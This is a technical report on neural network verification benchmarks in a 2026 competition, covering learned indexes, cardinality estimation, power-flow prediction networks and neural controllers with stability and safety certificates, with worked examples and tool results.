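A real learned index of the kind Kraska and colleagues proposed is a tree of models. They found that one model can easily narrow 100 million records to 10,000 but has difficulty getting down to hundreds. So the first model only chooses a second-stage model, which specialises in a small part of the data and predicts the record's position.

Verification tools could not handle the switch that chooses between models. For the 2021 competition, the benchmark's developers merged the tree into one giant network with extra neurons that imitated the switch, but this caused numerical instability. They have since trained a single network to replace the tree, in two versions with four and six layers of 128 neurons. The training method comes from *Building Verified Neural Networks for Computer Systems with Ouroboros*, which describes a system that alternates between training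 a network and verifying it.

The benchmark networks are probably too slow to be useful as indexes. Kraska and colleagues estimate that a model is faster than a B-tree on an ordinary processor if it needs fewer than about 400 arithmetic operations to narrow the search a hundredfold. A B-tree needs about three such steps for 150,000 keys, so the model's limit is roughly 1,200 operations. The smaller benchmark network has 33,000 parameters and needs about as many multiplications, more than 25 times that limit.

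Other learned indexes are simple enough that an engineer who chose one would have little use for a neural network verifier. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2026), a survey, describes three later designs, the PGM-index, FITing-tree and ALEX, which all use linear models. A straight line takes its highest and lowest values at the ends of a gap between stored keys, so testing the two neighbouring keys also covers every possible key between them, except in gaps where one line ends and the next begins. The PGM-index is also built to keep its error within a limit, ε. It needs at most n/(2ε) line segments for n keys, or 1,500 segments for 150,000 keys and an error limit of 50.

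### The 2026 results by task

α,β-CROWN proved all 194 instances in 2026, and no tool refuted any. Ladner and colleagues do not name the task of each instance, so the split in the table is an inference from the runtimes and blank cells, which fall into four distinct blocks.

| Tool | Video, one run (35) | Video, two runs (70) | Index (24) | Cardinality (65) | Total (194) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
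| α,β-CROWN | 35 | 70 | 24 | 65 | 194 |
| Vibecheck | 35 | 70 | 24 | 55 | 184 |
| PyRAT | 35 | 70 | 24 | 34 | 163 |
| NeuralSAT | 35 | 0 | 22 | 64 | 121 |
| n2v | 35 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 37 |
| NNV | 7 | 0 | 24 | 0 | 31 |
| SuperSimple | 26 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 26 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 22 | 0 | 22 |

The video instances are easy for any tool that can process them. With a single copy of the network, α,β-CROWN took 0.5 to 1.5 seconds per instance. With two copies, it took about five seconds, and PyRAT took less than two seconds on nearly all instances. The database index instances are also easy. NNV, which did poorly on the other tasks, needed at most 3.2 seconds per instance.

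Cardinality estimation takes longer. Over the last 23 instances, α,β-CROWN's time rises from 4 to 75 seconds. Vibecheck's rises from 44 to 291 seconds before it fails to answer the last seven. PyRAT stops giving answers after two instances, the second of which took 134 seconds. The steady increase suggests that each instance contains more checks than the one before, as in He and colleagues' experiment, and that Vibecheck and PyRAT ran out of time. For one cardinality instance, only α,β-CROWN found a proof.

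NeuralSAT probably lacks support for some operation in the doubled video networks, which would explain its 70 blanks on the video instances with two copies. Time does not explain them, since three other tools settled those instances in seconds. Nor does the doubling itself, since NeuralSAT proved all but one of the cardinality instances, some of which also use doubled networks. Missing support may also explain why several tools have no result for whole tasks. For example, the cardinality networks contain a sigmoid (a smooth S-shaped function), while nnenum is built for ReLU networks. CORA entered the benchmark but decided no instances. The difference between NNV's and n2v's results on the index also looks like a programming gap, since the same group develops both tools.

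All 65 properties in the 2026 competition held, but this is little evidence of how reliable such networks are. In 2022, He and colleagues generated about 87,000 properties for their cardinality networks, and at most half of the properties in each of four groups held. The proposers may have selected true properties or trained better networks, but either way the competition's instances are not a random sample of the properties an engineer would want to check.

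The annual results are also not directly comparable. Müller and colleagues list only the index and cardinality estimation for 2022, and *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) lists the same two. Video streaming first appears in the description for the 2024 competition. It now accounts for 105 of the 194 instances, so if the instances matched the descriptions, more than half of today's benchmark had no counterpart in 2022. The added video instances alone could raise the solve rate.

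### The wider study

The three tasks come from NN4SysBench, a larger collection by Lin and colleagues. It also includes networks that control how fast a computer sends data over the internet, schedule jobs on a cluster of machines, and test whether an item belongs to a set (a Bloom filter). Each application has an original version, with the network as its inventors designed it, and a compatible version that existing tools can process.

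Two of the extra applications needed their own workarounds. A network that controls sending rates should eventually speed up after congestion clears, but not necessarily at once. Lin and colleagues copy the network several times and feed each copy's output into the next, so that a single property covers several time steps. A Bloom filter is allowed a limited number of mistakes, so Lin and colleagues divide a map into 100 by 100 cells, verify each cell separately and count the cells that pass. A cell with even one bad point counts as a failure, which makes the estimate conservative.

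α,β-CROWN and Marabou were tested on 37 combinations of network and property type, with ten cases for each and a limit of 180 seconds. α,β-CROWN could process all 37, while Marabou could not process 18 of them and averaged the full 180 seconds on another. On the small networks for sending rates, Marabou took at most a quarter of a second, compared with two to three seconds for α,β-CROWN. Only α,β-CROWN had a graphics processor. The times include starting the program, which probably accounts for most of α,β-CROWN's time on these networks.

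Lin and colleagues' measurements suggest that the number of checks affects verification time more than network size does, although they conclude that larger networks take longer to verify. With the smaller index network, α,β-CROWN averaged 3 seconds on the properties with the fewest checks and 73 seconds on those with the most. Doubling the network's size raised the latter average to only 93 seconds. For video, a fivefold increase in parameters added about one second to a five-second check.

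The study was not meant to find faults in real systems. Lin and colleagues retrained all the networks themselves, so a violation may not apply to the original networks. They describe many of the properties as "better-to-obey" rather than "have-to-obey", and say that writing good properties is still an open problem.

### Proof or a check at run time

A learned index normally has a fallback for bad predictions. The program can look one place away from the predicted position, then two, four, eight and so on, until it has passed the key on both sides, and then search that range. Kraska and colleagues argue that strong error bounds "are not even needed" for this reason. Even if the prediction is completely wrong, finding a key among 200 million records takes fewer than 60 comparisons. They measured about 900 nanoseconds for a search of the whole list that used half as many comparisons, so a search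 from the worst prediction might take around two microseconds.

An engineer with a proved error limit could in principle remove the fallback, provided the database never changes and the proof covers every gap. The program would still have to search within the limit, but never beyond it. Removing the fallback would save very little computation, though, because the program can detect a bad prediction by comparing the key with the first and last entries of the search range. The proof would also soon stop holding in a database that accepts new records. Each insertion moves all later records by one place, so after 1,000 insertions near the start of the list, an error limit of 50 could have grown to 1,050.

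A proof is more useful for guaranteeing speed. If every lookup must finish within a fixed time, the engineer needs to know in advance how often the fallback will run and how long it can take. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* recommends combining a fallback with a certified or monitored error limit for such uses. *A Scalable Learned Index Scheme in Storage Systems* (2019) describes another safeguard, which replaces a model with a B-tree when the index is built if the model's largest error exceeds a threshold.

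Quick checks while the system is running can also enforce the simple video property. The player already measures the download conditions and receives the network's choice. If conditions are good and the network picks the lowest resolution, one line of code can switch to the next one up, which enforces the property on every input even if the network violates it. Similarly, a database can replace a negative row estimate with zero, and an estimate larger than the table with the table's size. In general, a program can enforce any property of a single run with little computation if it can quickly detect the inputs concerned and has an acceptable output to substitute. Verification before release can still find the fault while there is time to retrain, and it avoids relying on a substitute that may be a poor choice.

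Monotonicity is harder to check at run time, because the program would have to run the network again on too many other inputs. The accuracy of a row estimate is even harder to check, because the true count is available only after the database has chosen a plan and run the query. A proof is most useful in these cases, because it covers every pair of inputs in the region, or every cutoff between two known counts, before the first query arrives.

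## Power grids: checking a network that predicts generator settings

A power grid operator has to decide how much electricity each generator should produce to meet demand at the lowest cost, without overloading a line or letting a voltage leave its permitted range. For grids that use alternating current, engineers call this problem AC optimal power flow. Operators need new plans constantly because demand changes all day, but the equations contain products, sines and cosines, which make them difficult to solve for a large grid. *Scalable Exact Verification of Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Optimal Power Flow* (2024) describes neural networks as a promising tool because they estimate the solution much faster than traditional methods. However, it is hard to tell how bad the worst estimate could be.

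The benchmark ml4acopf, from the Georgia Institute of Technology and Los Alamos National Laboratory, covers networks that predict generator settings. Unlike a database's row estimate, a predicted power plan is easy to check immediately, because every valid plan satisfies known equations. The benchmark tests how far the predictions can violate those equations when demand varies around a given pattern.

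### The equations inside the network

A grid consists of lines and buses, the junctions where lines, generators and consumers meet. Each bus has a voltage magnitude v and an angle θ, which describes the timing of the alternating voltage. For a line between buses i and j with electrical constants g and b, the active power that leaves bus i is

flowᵢⱼ = g vᵢ² − vᵢvⱼ [g cos(θᵢ − θⱼ) + b sin(θᵢ − θⱼ)].

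Active power runs lamps and motors. Reactive power, which flows back and forth between the grid and the equipment, follows a similar equation. If g = 0, b = −10, both voltages are 1, and the angles differ by 0.1 radians, the active power flow is 10 × sin(0.1), or about 0.998. Engineers usually measure power in units of 100 megawatts, so this is about 99.8 megawatts.

The active power at each bus has to balance:

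mismatchᵢ = generationᵢ − demandᵢ − (the sum of flowᵢⱼ over all lines at bus i) = 0.

A predicted plan rarely balances power exactly. If the network in the example predicted an angle difference of 0.11 instead of 0.1, the calculated flow would rise by about 10 megawatts, and neither end of the line would balance. Since power in a real grid always balances, a mismatch means the actual flows will differ from the plan. Some generator has to make up the difference, which may overload a line that looked safe.

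The benchmark's network has two parts. The first is a ReLU network that predicts the plan from the active and reactive demand at each load. The second calculates the constraint violations from that plan, using sines, cosines, squares and sigmoids. The original VNN-LIB format did not support trigonometric functions, so the proposers built these formulas into the network. Version 2.0 of the format allows nonlinear constraints.

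AI4OPT's *ml4acopf benchmark* (2023) describes the version for a grid with 14 buses, 5 generators, 11 loads and 20 lines. The network has 22 inputs and 186 outputs: 10 for the generators, 28 for the voltages, 80 for the line flows, 40 for the line limits and 28 for the mismatches. There are four kinds of properties to verify.

| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Power balance | The mismatch at each bus is close to zero |
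| Thermal limit | The flow on each line stays within the line's limits |
| Generation bounds | Each generator's active and reactive output stays within its range |
| Voltage bounds | The voltage magnitude at each bus stays within its range |

AI4OPT's example of "close to zero" is within 1% of the demand at the bus, or within 0.001 units if that is larger. If one unit is 100 megawatts, a bus with a demand of 50 megawatts could be off by up to half a megawatt.

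Generation and voltage bounds can be much easier to satisfy than power balance. A sigmoid always returns a number between 0 and 1, so a designer can calculate a generator's output as

minimum + (maximum − minimum) × sigmoid(z),

which respects the bounds whatever the network predicts for z. If the benchmark uses its sigmoids in this way, some of its properties are true by design.

### Splitting a curve

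A ReLU is linear on each side of zero, so a tool needs only one split to get two linear pieces. A sine or a square stays curved no matter how many times the tool splits it, but shorter pieces are closer to straight.

For x between 0 and 2, for example, x² lies between the lines 2x − 1 and 2x, which are 1 apart. Splitting the range at x = 1 gives the lines x − 0.25 and x on the left half, and 3x − 2.25 and 3x − 2 on the right half, which reduces the gap to 0.25. Each further halving divides the gap by four, so after ten halvings it is less than a millionth, though it never reaches zero. Products behave similarly. If two voltages both lie between 0.9 and 1.1, a tool can enclose their product between two planes with an error of at most 0.04, and halving both ranges reduces this to 0.01.

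Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, developed this into a general method called GenBaB, which is now part of α,β-CROWN. For a smooth function on a range from l to u, GenBaB looks for the split point p that leaves the smallest total area between the upper and lower lines:

area(p) = ∫ₗᵖ (upper₁ − lower₁) dx + ∫ₚᵘ (upper₂ − lower₂) dx.

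For x², the best point to split a range is the middle. A sine curves more in some places than in others, so its best point is often elsewhere. GenBaB calculates the best points for many possible ranges in advance, stores them in a table and looks them up during verification. Preparing the table took less than two minutes for a network with sines.

The tool also has to choose which neuron to split. Recalculating the final bounds for every candidate would take too long, so GenBaB estimates how much each split would improve the result, using saved linear bounds that express the candidate's value in terms of the network's inputs. Shi and colleagues tested these ideas on 100 difficult robustness checks of an image classifier that uses sine functions. The tool proved 4 without splitting, and 9 when it split in the middle and chose neurons with a rule adapted from ReLU networks. Choosing neurons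 with the new estimate raised the total to 56, and adding the precalculated split points raised it to 60.

A smooth function can be split infinitely many times, so branch and bound has a weaker guarantee of finishing than it does for a ReLU network. If the largest possible mismatch is 0.0099 and the limit is 0.01, the tool needs bounds accurate to 0.0001, which takes seven halvings for the square in the example. If the largest mismatch equals the limit exactly, the bounds may approach the limit forever without settling the question. So even in principle, the method is exact only for properties that hold or fail by some margin. In *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, PyRAT's developers describe their tool as complete only for ReLU-based networks. The proofs are no weaker than those for ReLU networks, because the lines always enclose the curve.

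### 68 of 69 instances

In 2026 the time limit averaged ten minutes per instance. Ladner and colleagues report these verdicts for the seven tools that proved at least one property:

| Tool | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 60 | 6 | 3 |
| NeuralSAT | 45 | 3 | 21 |
| PyRAT | 34 | 6 | 29 |
| NNV | 16 | 3 | 50 |
| SuperSimple | 17 | 0 | 52 |
| n2v | 13 | 3 | 53 |

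α,β-CROWN took less than three seconds for 48 of its 62 proofs and less than 0.6 seconds for each refutation. The other 14 proofs took between 4 and 308 seconds. Vibecheck confirmed all but two of the proofs, often in about 0.2 seconds, and it needed only 14 seconds for the one that took α,β-CROWN 308. Nearly all of PyRAT's answers came within five seconds, so a somewhat longer time limit would probably not have helped it much. No tool decided the last instance.

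There are fewer than 68 distinct findings. The benchmark combines nine networks with 23 property files to make 69 instances, which suggests three versions of the network for each of three grids. The refutations support this, because seven tools, including SobolBox, found counterexamples for the same three instances. Only α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT found them for the other three. The six refutations therefore probably come from two false properties, each tested on three versions of a network. If so, α,β-CROWN proved the undecided instance's property on the other two versions.

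The networks have 4,000 to 680,000 parameters and 22 to 402 inputs. Each load contributes two inputs, so the largest grid has 201 loads, which matches a standard test system with 300 buses. Robustness properties for images let more inputs vary, but this benchmark also requires the tools to bound the physical formulas.

### Wider support since 2023

The benchmark first appeared in *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)*, with the same description as in 2026. Shi and colleagues, who describe their method, GenBaB, as the first to support the problem, tested it on the 23 instances from that year. An attack refuted one, and GenBaB proved the other 22. Bound propagation alone, without any splitting, proved 16. Splitting only the ReLUs raised this to 18 with α,β-CROWN's usual rule for choosing neurons and to 21 with the new rule. Splitting the smooth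 functions as well proved the remaining property.

GenBaB had already settled every instance from 2023, but the 2026 solve rate of 98.6% does not show that α,β-CROWN has got worse, because the instances have probably changed. The earlier set had one false property, and the current one seems to have two.

The clearer change is that more tools now handle the benchmark. In 2024 it was in the extended track, and neither NeuralSAT nor NNV entered it. By 2026 it had moved to the regular track, where NeuralSAT decided 48 instances and NNV decided 19. An engineer can now check most of α,β-CROWN's answers with a second tool, and many with a third.

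### Thresholds chosen to defeat an attack

The proposers acknowledge two limits to the benchmark's realism. They start from a pattern of demand for which a valid plan exists and then vary the loads, but they note that these variations do not exactly match physical laws. One likely problem is that each input varies separately. A factory that uses more active power normally uses more reactive power too, but the benchmark also allows one to rise as the other falls. Some of the resulting patterns may have no valid plan, in which case a counterexample does not show a fault in the network.

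The proposers also adjusted the size of the variations and the permitted violations by testing whether a simple attack could easily find a counterexample. This keeps the benchmark from being trivial, but the thresholds don't come from an operator's requirements. Suppose an attack finds a mismatch of 0.8 megawatts, and the operator can tolerate only 0.5. If a proposer raised the threshold to 1 megawatt, the property would probably be true and interesting to test a verifier on, but a proof of it would be of little use to the operator.

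This selection also explains much of the high share of proofs. The result does show that the tools can prove that no larger violation exists nearby, which a failed attack only suggests. An operator would still need to know whether the proved threshold is acceptable. None of the four kinds of property concerns cost, so a network that always proposed a needlessly expensive plan could pass. They also do not cover the failure of a line, although operators normally plan for the loss of any single line.

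### From 300 buses to a national grid

A national transmission grid can have thousands of buses, so even the largest benchmark grid is small. Proving properties over a wider range of demand is also hard. Extending a proof from variations of 10% to variations of 20% would take 2²² regions of the original size, about four million, even for the 14-bus grid. For 402 inputs this is infeasible, so the tools need either better bounds over large regions or a way to exclude unrealistic patterns of demand.

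Verification tools from VNN-COMP had no natural way to include physical constraints on the inputs, so *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models* (2023) adds linear constraints to the quantity that the tool bounds. Suppose two loads x and y each lie between 90 and 110 megawatts and always add up to 200. A tool given only the separate ranges computes an upper bound of 220 for x + y. Subtracting (x + y − 200), which is zero for every allowed pair of loads, lowers the bound to 200. Subtracting any multiple of this expression keeps the bound valid, so a tool can search for the multiple that tightens it most.

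The same paper combines many checks into one. Since

max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a),

a few extra ReLU layers can calculate the worst violation over all the lines of a grid. The tool then needs to bound only that number, instead of checking each line separately.

Researchers have also trained networks with verification in mind. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) includes worst-case violations in the training objective and reports the first verification of all operational constraints for large networks of this kind. Its grids range from 57 to 793 buses, and the largest has more than twice as many buses as the largest grid probably used in ml4acopf. That is closer to practical scale but still much smaller than a large national grid.

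An operator can use a network safely before such proofs exist. The second part of the benchmark's network is a quick check on the first, and a control room could run it on every predicted plan. If a violation is too large, a conventional solver can take over, perhaps with the prediction as its starting point. But if the solver can't finish in time, the check only detects the problem. A proof in advance would show for which patterns of demand the violation cannot exceed the operator's chosen threshold.

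## Control: stability, safety certificates and cruise control

A controller repeatedly measures the state of a machine and chooses an action, such as the thrust of a rotor or the acceleration of a car. Each action changes the state the controller measures next, so small errors can build up. Engineers therefore want guarantees about a whole run, for example that a drone returns to its hover after a gust of wind, or that a car never gets too close to the one ahead.

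The tools in VNN-COMP bound what a network computes in one pass, but a controller runs its network repeatedly, with no fixed number of passes. A certificate reduces the problem to a single step. It is a function that gives every state a number, and engineers choose it so that a condition on one step implies the stability or safety requirement for every later step. A tool can then check that condition over a region of states. Two of the 2026 benchmarks, LSNC-ReLU and cersyve, use certificates that are themselves neural networks, and a third concerns cruise control.

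### Stability as a condition on one step

Let x be the state and π the controller, a neural network that returns the action π(x). The dynamics f give the state one time step later:

x′ = f(x, π(x)).

Suppose the goal is to bring the system to rest at x = 0. A Lyapunov function, which takes its name from the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, is a function V with these properties:

- V(0) = 0,
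- V(x) > 0 for every other state x in the region,
- V(x′) < V(x) for every other state x in the region.

V acts as a measure of how far the system still has to go, and it falls at every step. The argument works only while the system stays where the conditions hold, so engineers look for a limit c such that the conditions hold at every state with V(x) < c. As long as no step takes the system outside the region that the tool checked, a system that starts in this set stays in it, because leaving would require V to rise. The states from which the system reaches the goal form its region of attraction.

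For a small example, let x be a robot's distance from a line in metres, positive on one side and negative on the other. Without control the distance grows by 20% per step. The controller pushes the robot back by x, but never by more than 1 metre:

x′ = 1.2x − clip(x, −1, 1).

Two ReLUs can compute the clip operation as ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x − 1) − 1. Let V(x) = |x|, which equals ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

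| x | x′ | Change in V |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.4 |
| 2 | 1.4 | −0.6 |
| 4 | 3.8 | −0.2 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 6 | 6.2 | +0.2 |

The robot returns to the line from any distance below 5 metres. At 5 metres the largest push cancels the drift, and beyond that the robot drifts away.

To check this, an engineer joins the controller, the dynamics and two copies of V into one network. Its input is x. The first layers calculate the action and the next ones the new state, while a side connection carries x forward unchanged. One copy of V then evaluates x, the other evaluates x′, and the output is the decrease

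D(x) = V(x) − V(f(x, π(x))).

The property requires D(x) to be positive at every state in the region, so the check does not depend on any test data.

For x between 2 and 4, V(x) lies between 2 and 4 and V(x′) between 1.4 and 3.8. Subtracting these ranges gives a decrease between −1.8 and 2.6, which doesn't show whether V falls. A tool that carries formulas through the layers instead gets a decrease of x − (1.2x − 1) = 1 − 0.2x, which lies between 0.2 and 0.6. This proves, without simulation, that V falls by at least 0.2 per step from every starting point in the range, so the robot gets within 2 metres in at most ten steps. (From 4 metres it needs seven.)

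The check gets harder close to the goal. For x between 0 and 1, the decrease is 0.8x, which shrinks to zero as the robot reaches the line, so even slightly loose bounds cannot show that it is positive. Engineers can exclude a small area around the goal from the check. The proof then shows that the system reaches that area, but not that it settles at the exact goal.

### Staying out of forbidden states

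For many machines it is enough to avoid certain states. Let g(x) ≤ 0 describe the allowed ones. Checking that the current state is allowed does not make a system safe, since a car that is a metre from a wall and travelling at full speed has not hit anything yet. A safety certificate is a function h that marks a smaller set of states, those with h(x) ≤ 0, and meets two conditions:

- constraint satisfaction: if h(x) ≤ 0, then g(x) ≤ 0,
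- forward invariance: if h(x) ≤ 0, then h(x′) ≤ 0.

Every marked state is allowed, and a system in a marked state moves only to marked states, so it stays safe for good.

Suppose walls stand 6 metres from the robot's line on both sides. The function h(x) = |x| − 4 is a valid certificate, because a robot within 4 metres of the line is within 3.8 metres after the next step. The function h(x) = |x| − 5.5 meets only the first condition. A robot at 5.5 metres is in an allowed state, but it moves to 5.6 metres and hits the wall three steps later.

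The engineer can again build both conditions into one network. The table shows how the leading tool, α,β-CROWN, did on the three control benchmarks.

| Benchmark | System | Average time limit | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cersyve | Common control tasks with 2 to 6 state variables | 90 seconds | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| LSNC-ReLU | Drone with 6 state variables | 27 seconds | 68 | 12 | 0 |
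| adaptive_cruise_control_non_linear_2026 | Car that follows another | 100 seconds | 34 | 16 | 0 |

### cersyve: certificates before and after repair

Yujie Yang and colleagues at Tsinghua University and Carnegie Mellon University proposed cersyve, a benchmark of nine control tasks with two networks each. One network contains a certificate after its initial training, and the other contains the same certificate after fine-tuning. Each network also includes the dynamics, the controller and the constraints, and has 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. The property covers the whole bounded state space, whereas the ACAS Xu properties cover only parts of theirs.

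The 2026 competition used 12 networks, each with one instance. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and NeuralSAT decided all 12, and PyRAT and CORA each missed one proof. The instances split evenly into six proofs and six refutations. This would make sense if the competition used six tasks and, in each, the initial certificate failed and the fine-tuned one held, although Ladner and colleagues do not say which network belongs to which instance. If so, the benchmark follows a sensible workflow in which a tool refutes a certificate, further training repairs it, and a second check proves the repaired version.

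A controller may still be safe when its certificate is refuted, because the engineer may only have claimed too large a safe set. In the robot example, |x| − 5.5 fails while |x| − 4 succeeds for the same controller.

α,β-CROWN took about 0.2 seconds for each of the six refutations, and SuperSimple's basic attack also found them all. SuperSimple proved nothing, however, so the proofs seem to need splitting. α,β-CROWN took between 1.0 and 2.8 seconds per proof. On the hardest one, Vibecheck took 10.6 seconds and NeuralSAT about 87, which is close to the average time limit. An engineer with a somewhat larger system might therefore have only two tools to choose from.

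### LSNC-ReLU: a drone in a vertical plane

LSNC-ReLU, which the α,β-CROWN team proposed, uses a Lyapunov function for a simplified drone. The drone, a 2D quadrotor, moves only in a vertical plane and has a rotor on each side. Its six state variables are its horizontal position, height and tilt, and the rate at which each of these changes. If the rotors produce the thrusts u₁ and u₂ and the drone tilts by an angle θ, then the standard equations include

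sideways force = −(u₁ + u₂) sin θ,
lift = (u₁ + u₂) cos θ.

The drone has to tilt to move sideways. At a tilt of 10 degrees, 10 newtons of thrust provide 1.7 newtons of sideways force and 9.8 newtons of lift. To stop, the drone has to tilt the other way, so a controller that reacts too strongly can make it swing back and forth with growing speed.

Each instance concerns a random ring of states where c₁ < V(x) < c₂. In the robot example, the rows at 2 and 4 metres mark the edges of such a ring. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck decided all 80 instances and agreed on 68 proofs and 12 refutations. NNV found nine of the refutations and PyRAT eight, but neither proved any instance. NeuralSAT, which its developers entered in every benchmark of the regular track, decided none of these instances.

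α,β-CROWN took 12.8 to 16.0 seconds per proof and about 0.3 seconds to refute a false property. Vibecheck took 9.4 to 11.6 seconds per proof. The proof times vary little, which suggests that most of the work is the same whichever ring the instance specifies.

PyRAT and NNV may just have been too slow for the time limits, which total 0.6 hours. The rules allow six hours, so the proposers could have given every tool about ten times as long. α,β-CROWN used around half of the 27 seconds allowed for each proof. An engineer who could wait an hour might find that PyRAT and NNV succeed.

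The combined network has only 275 parameters, compared with about 13,000 in an ACAS Xu network, but a typical proof took α,β-CROWN roughly ten times as long. This is probably partly because the network has six inputs rather than five. The condition is also harder to prove, because V may fall only slightly in a step and the tool has to show that it falls from every state in the ring.

Since the rings are random, the 68 proofs may not add up to a proof of stability. If the tools proved the condition for V between 0.1 and 0.4 and between 0.5 and 0.9, the drone could still get stuck between 0.4 and 0.5. An engineer would check one ring that extends from a small area around the hover to the edge of the intended region. The 12 refutations may come from rings that reach beyond the region where V works, which would show where the guarantee ends, or from states close to the hover, where the decrease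 is smallest.

### Why the drone was within reach

The proposers trained a shallow ReLU network to imitate the drone's dynamics and used it in place of the original equations, so the combined network contains no sines or cosines. They note that earlier work on the same problem used general nonlinear dynamics. With the replacement, tools that support only ReLUs can run the benchmark, though most of them still failed to prove anything.

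The proposers also made verification easier by training the controller and V with CT-BaB (certified training with branch and bound), a method that Zhouxing Shi, Cho-Jui Hsieh and Huan Zhang published in 2024. Certified training favours weights that are easy to verify because it penalises the network when the bounds for a whole box of states fail to prove the condition, whereas ordinary training penalises violations at individual states. CT-BaB also splits the boxes with the worst bounds and continues training on the pieces.

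In the robot example, with the earlier crude ranges, a tool can prove the decrease near x = 4 only on boxes less than 0.2 metres wide. Sixteen equal boxes are enough to cover the range from 2 to 4. But if a system with six state variables needed 16 pieces along each, it would require 16⁶, or nearly 17 million, boxes. Tighter bounds allow larger boxes, and doubling their width along all six variables would reduce the number by a factor of 64.

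α,β-CROWN has a further technique for reducing this work, which its developers call Clip-and-Verify. In their contribution to the report by Kaulen and colleagues, they explain that it removes the part of a box that the current bounds already settle. Suppose two state variables x and y both lie between 0 and 1, and the tool has calculated that

D(x, y) ≥ 3x + y − 1.

The condition holds wherever the right-hand side is positive. Any state still open must satisfy 3x + y ≤ 1, and since y is at least 0, x is at most 1/3. The tool can therefore shrink the box to a third of its size without creating any new subproblems. Ordinary splitting at x = 0.5 would settle the right half and keep the whole left half. Bounds on the smaller box are also tighter, including those for neurons in the middle of the network, so the next round may settle what remains.

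The developers say that Clip-and-Verify can more than halve the problem size and total running time for neural Lyapunov functions. If the saving was similar on LSNC-ReLU, α,β-CROWN would have needed more than 25 seconds for each proof without it, and many proofs would have missed the time limit. Vibecheck was faster on the proofs, and its developers do not list Clip-and-Verify among their methods, so the technique is not essential.

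### What the approximate dynamics leave unproved

The 68 proofs apply to a drone that moves exactly as the dynamics network predicts, which a real drone does not. The network also only approximates the original equations, because a small ReLU network cannot reproduce a sine exactly. The cersyve networks, too, contain only ReLUs and linear steps, so the tasks with smooth nonlinear dynamics presumably also rely on approximations.

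An engineer can allow for the error if its size is known. Suppose the true next state is never more than e away from the predicted one, and V changes by at most L when the state moves by 1. Then

true decrease ≥ D(x) − L × e.

In the robot example, L is 1. If the prediction can be wrong by 0.1 metres, V still falls where D(x) exceeds 0.1, which is at distances between 0.125 and 4.5 metres. The guaranteed region of attraction therefore shrinks from 5 metres to 4.5, and the robot approaches a band of 12.5 centimetres on either side of the line instead of the line itself. With an error of 0.3 metres, the guarantee would no longer hold everywhere between 2 and 4 metres, because the decrease at 4 metres is only 0.2.

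The description of LSNC-ReLU gives no bound on the error of the dynamics network. Measuring the error at many sampled states would give an estimate, but a proof needs a bound that holds for every state and thrust in the region. A verification tool could bound the difference between the network and the original equations. Those equations contain sines and cosines, so the tool would need the methods for smooth functions that α,β-CROWN uses on power grids. Alternatively, the tool could avoid the approximation by checking the Lyapunov condition with the original equations.

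The condition also assumes that the controller receives the exact state. But a drone must estimate its position and speed from sensors, and an image-based controller like the one for aircraft taxiing would also need a model of the camera. Wind and worn rotors add further errors, which an engineer would have to include in e.

### Cruise control with a nonlinear property

Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a set speed and slows it down when it comes too close to the vehicle ahead. The benchmark has one network and 50 properties and is available only in version 2.0 of the VNN-LIB format. Ladner and colleagues had not obtained a description from its proposers, so the model and the property have to be inferred.

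The words "non linear" in the name and the choice of format suggest that the property contains squares or products, which version 1.0 could not express. A natural candidate is a rule about braking distance. Let d be the gap to the car ahead, v the speed at which the gap is closing, and B the strongest possible braking. If the car ahead keeps a constant speed, the following car can avoid a collision as long as

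d ≥ v² / (2B).

This is a safety certificate with h(d, v) = v²/(2B) − d. Forward invariance requires the rule to hold again after the network has chosen an acceleration a and a time step T has passed:

d − vT − aT²/2 ≥ (v + aT)² / (2B).

Suppose the gap closes at 10 metres per second, full braking is 5 metres per second squared, and the network sets the acceleration ten times a second. The rule then requires a gap of at least 10 metres, so the car is safe at 11.2 metres. But if the network accelerates by 2 metres per second squared, the gap after the next step is 10.19 metres and the rule requires 10.40, so the car can no longer avoid a collision by braking. Full braking would have left a gap of 10.2 metres, with only 9.0 required.

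If the benchmark uses a property of this kind, a proof for the whole range of gaps and speeds would guarantee safety for a trip of any length. A counterexample would be a gap and a speed at which the network brakes too late. The squared terms make the proof harder, as they do for power grids, and one of them contains the acceleration, which is the network's own output.

α,β-CROWN decided all 50 instances, with 34 proofs and 16 refutations. Vibecheck and PyRAT each decided 49, with 32 proofs and 17 refutations, so the tools contradict each other on at least one instance. n2v decided 39 and NNV decided 19. Ladner and colleagues do not publish runtimes for the individual instances, but every answer came within the time limit, which averaged about 100 seconds. Five tools with some success is a good result for a new kind of property. The controller itself did less well, since about a third of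 the properties are false.

### Following a controller through time

Certificates can be difficult to find, but engineers can also analyse a controller without one, using reachability analysis. They start with a set of possible states and calculate a set that contains every state the system could reach after one step, then after two, and so on. If none of these sets contains a forbidden state, the system is safe up to the last step calculated.

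The annual ARCH-COMP competition, named after the workshop that hosts it (Applied Verification for Continuous and Hybrid Systems), has a category for neural controllers that tests tools for this task. Sasaki (2026) lists 12 benchmarks and four tools in the 2026 edition: CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach. Only CORA also entered VNN-COMP that year. As an example of the closed-loop task, CORA's developers describe controlling a car so that it keeps a safe distance over some period of time.

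The dynamics in this field are usually differential equations. JuliaReach's *Adaptive Cruise Control (ACC)* gives a model in which each car has a position x, a speed v and an actual acceleration γ, which follows the commanded acceleration a with a delay:

dx/dt = v,
dv/dt = γ,
dγ/dt = −2γ + 2a − 0.0001v².

The last term represents friction. At a steady 30 metres per second it equals 0.09, which lowers the car's eventual acceleration by 0.045 metres per second squared. The delay matters more, because a car that receives a command to brake keeps its old acceleration for a moment. The simple braking rule above leaves out this delay, so a proof of that rule would not carry over to this model without an extra safety margin.

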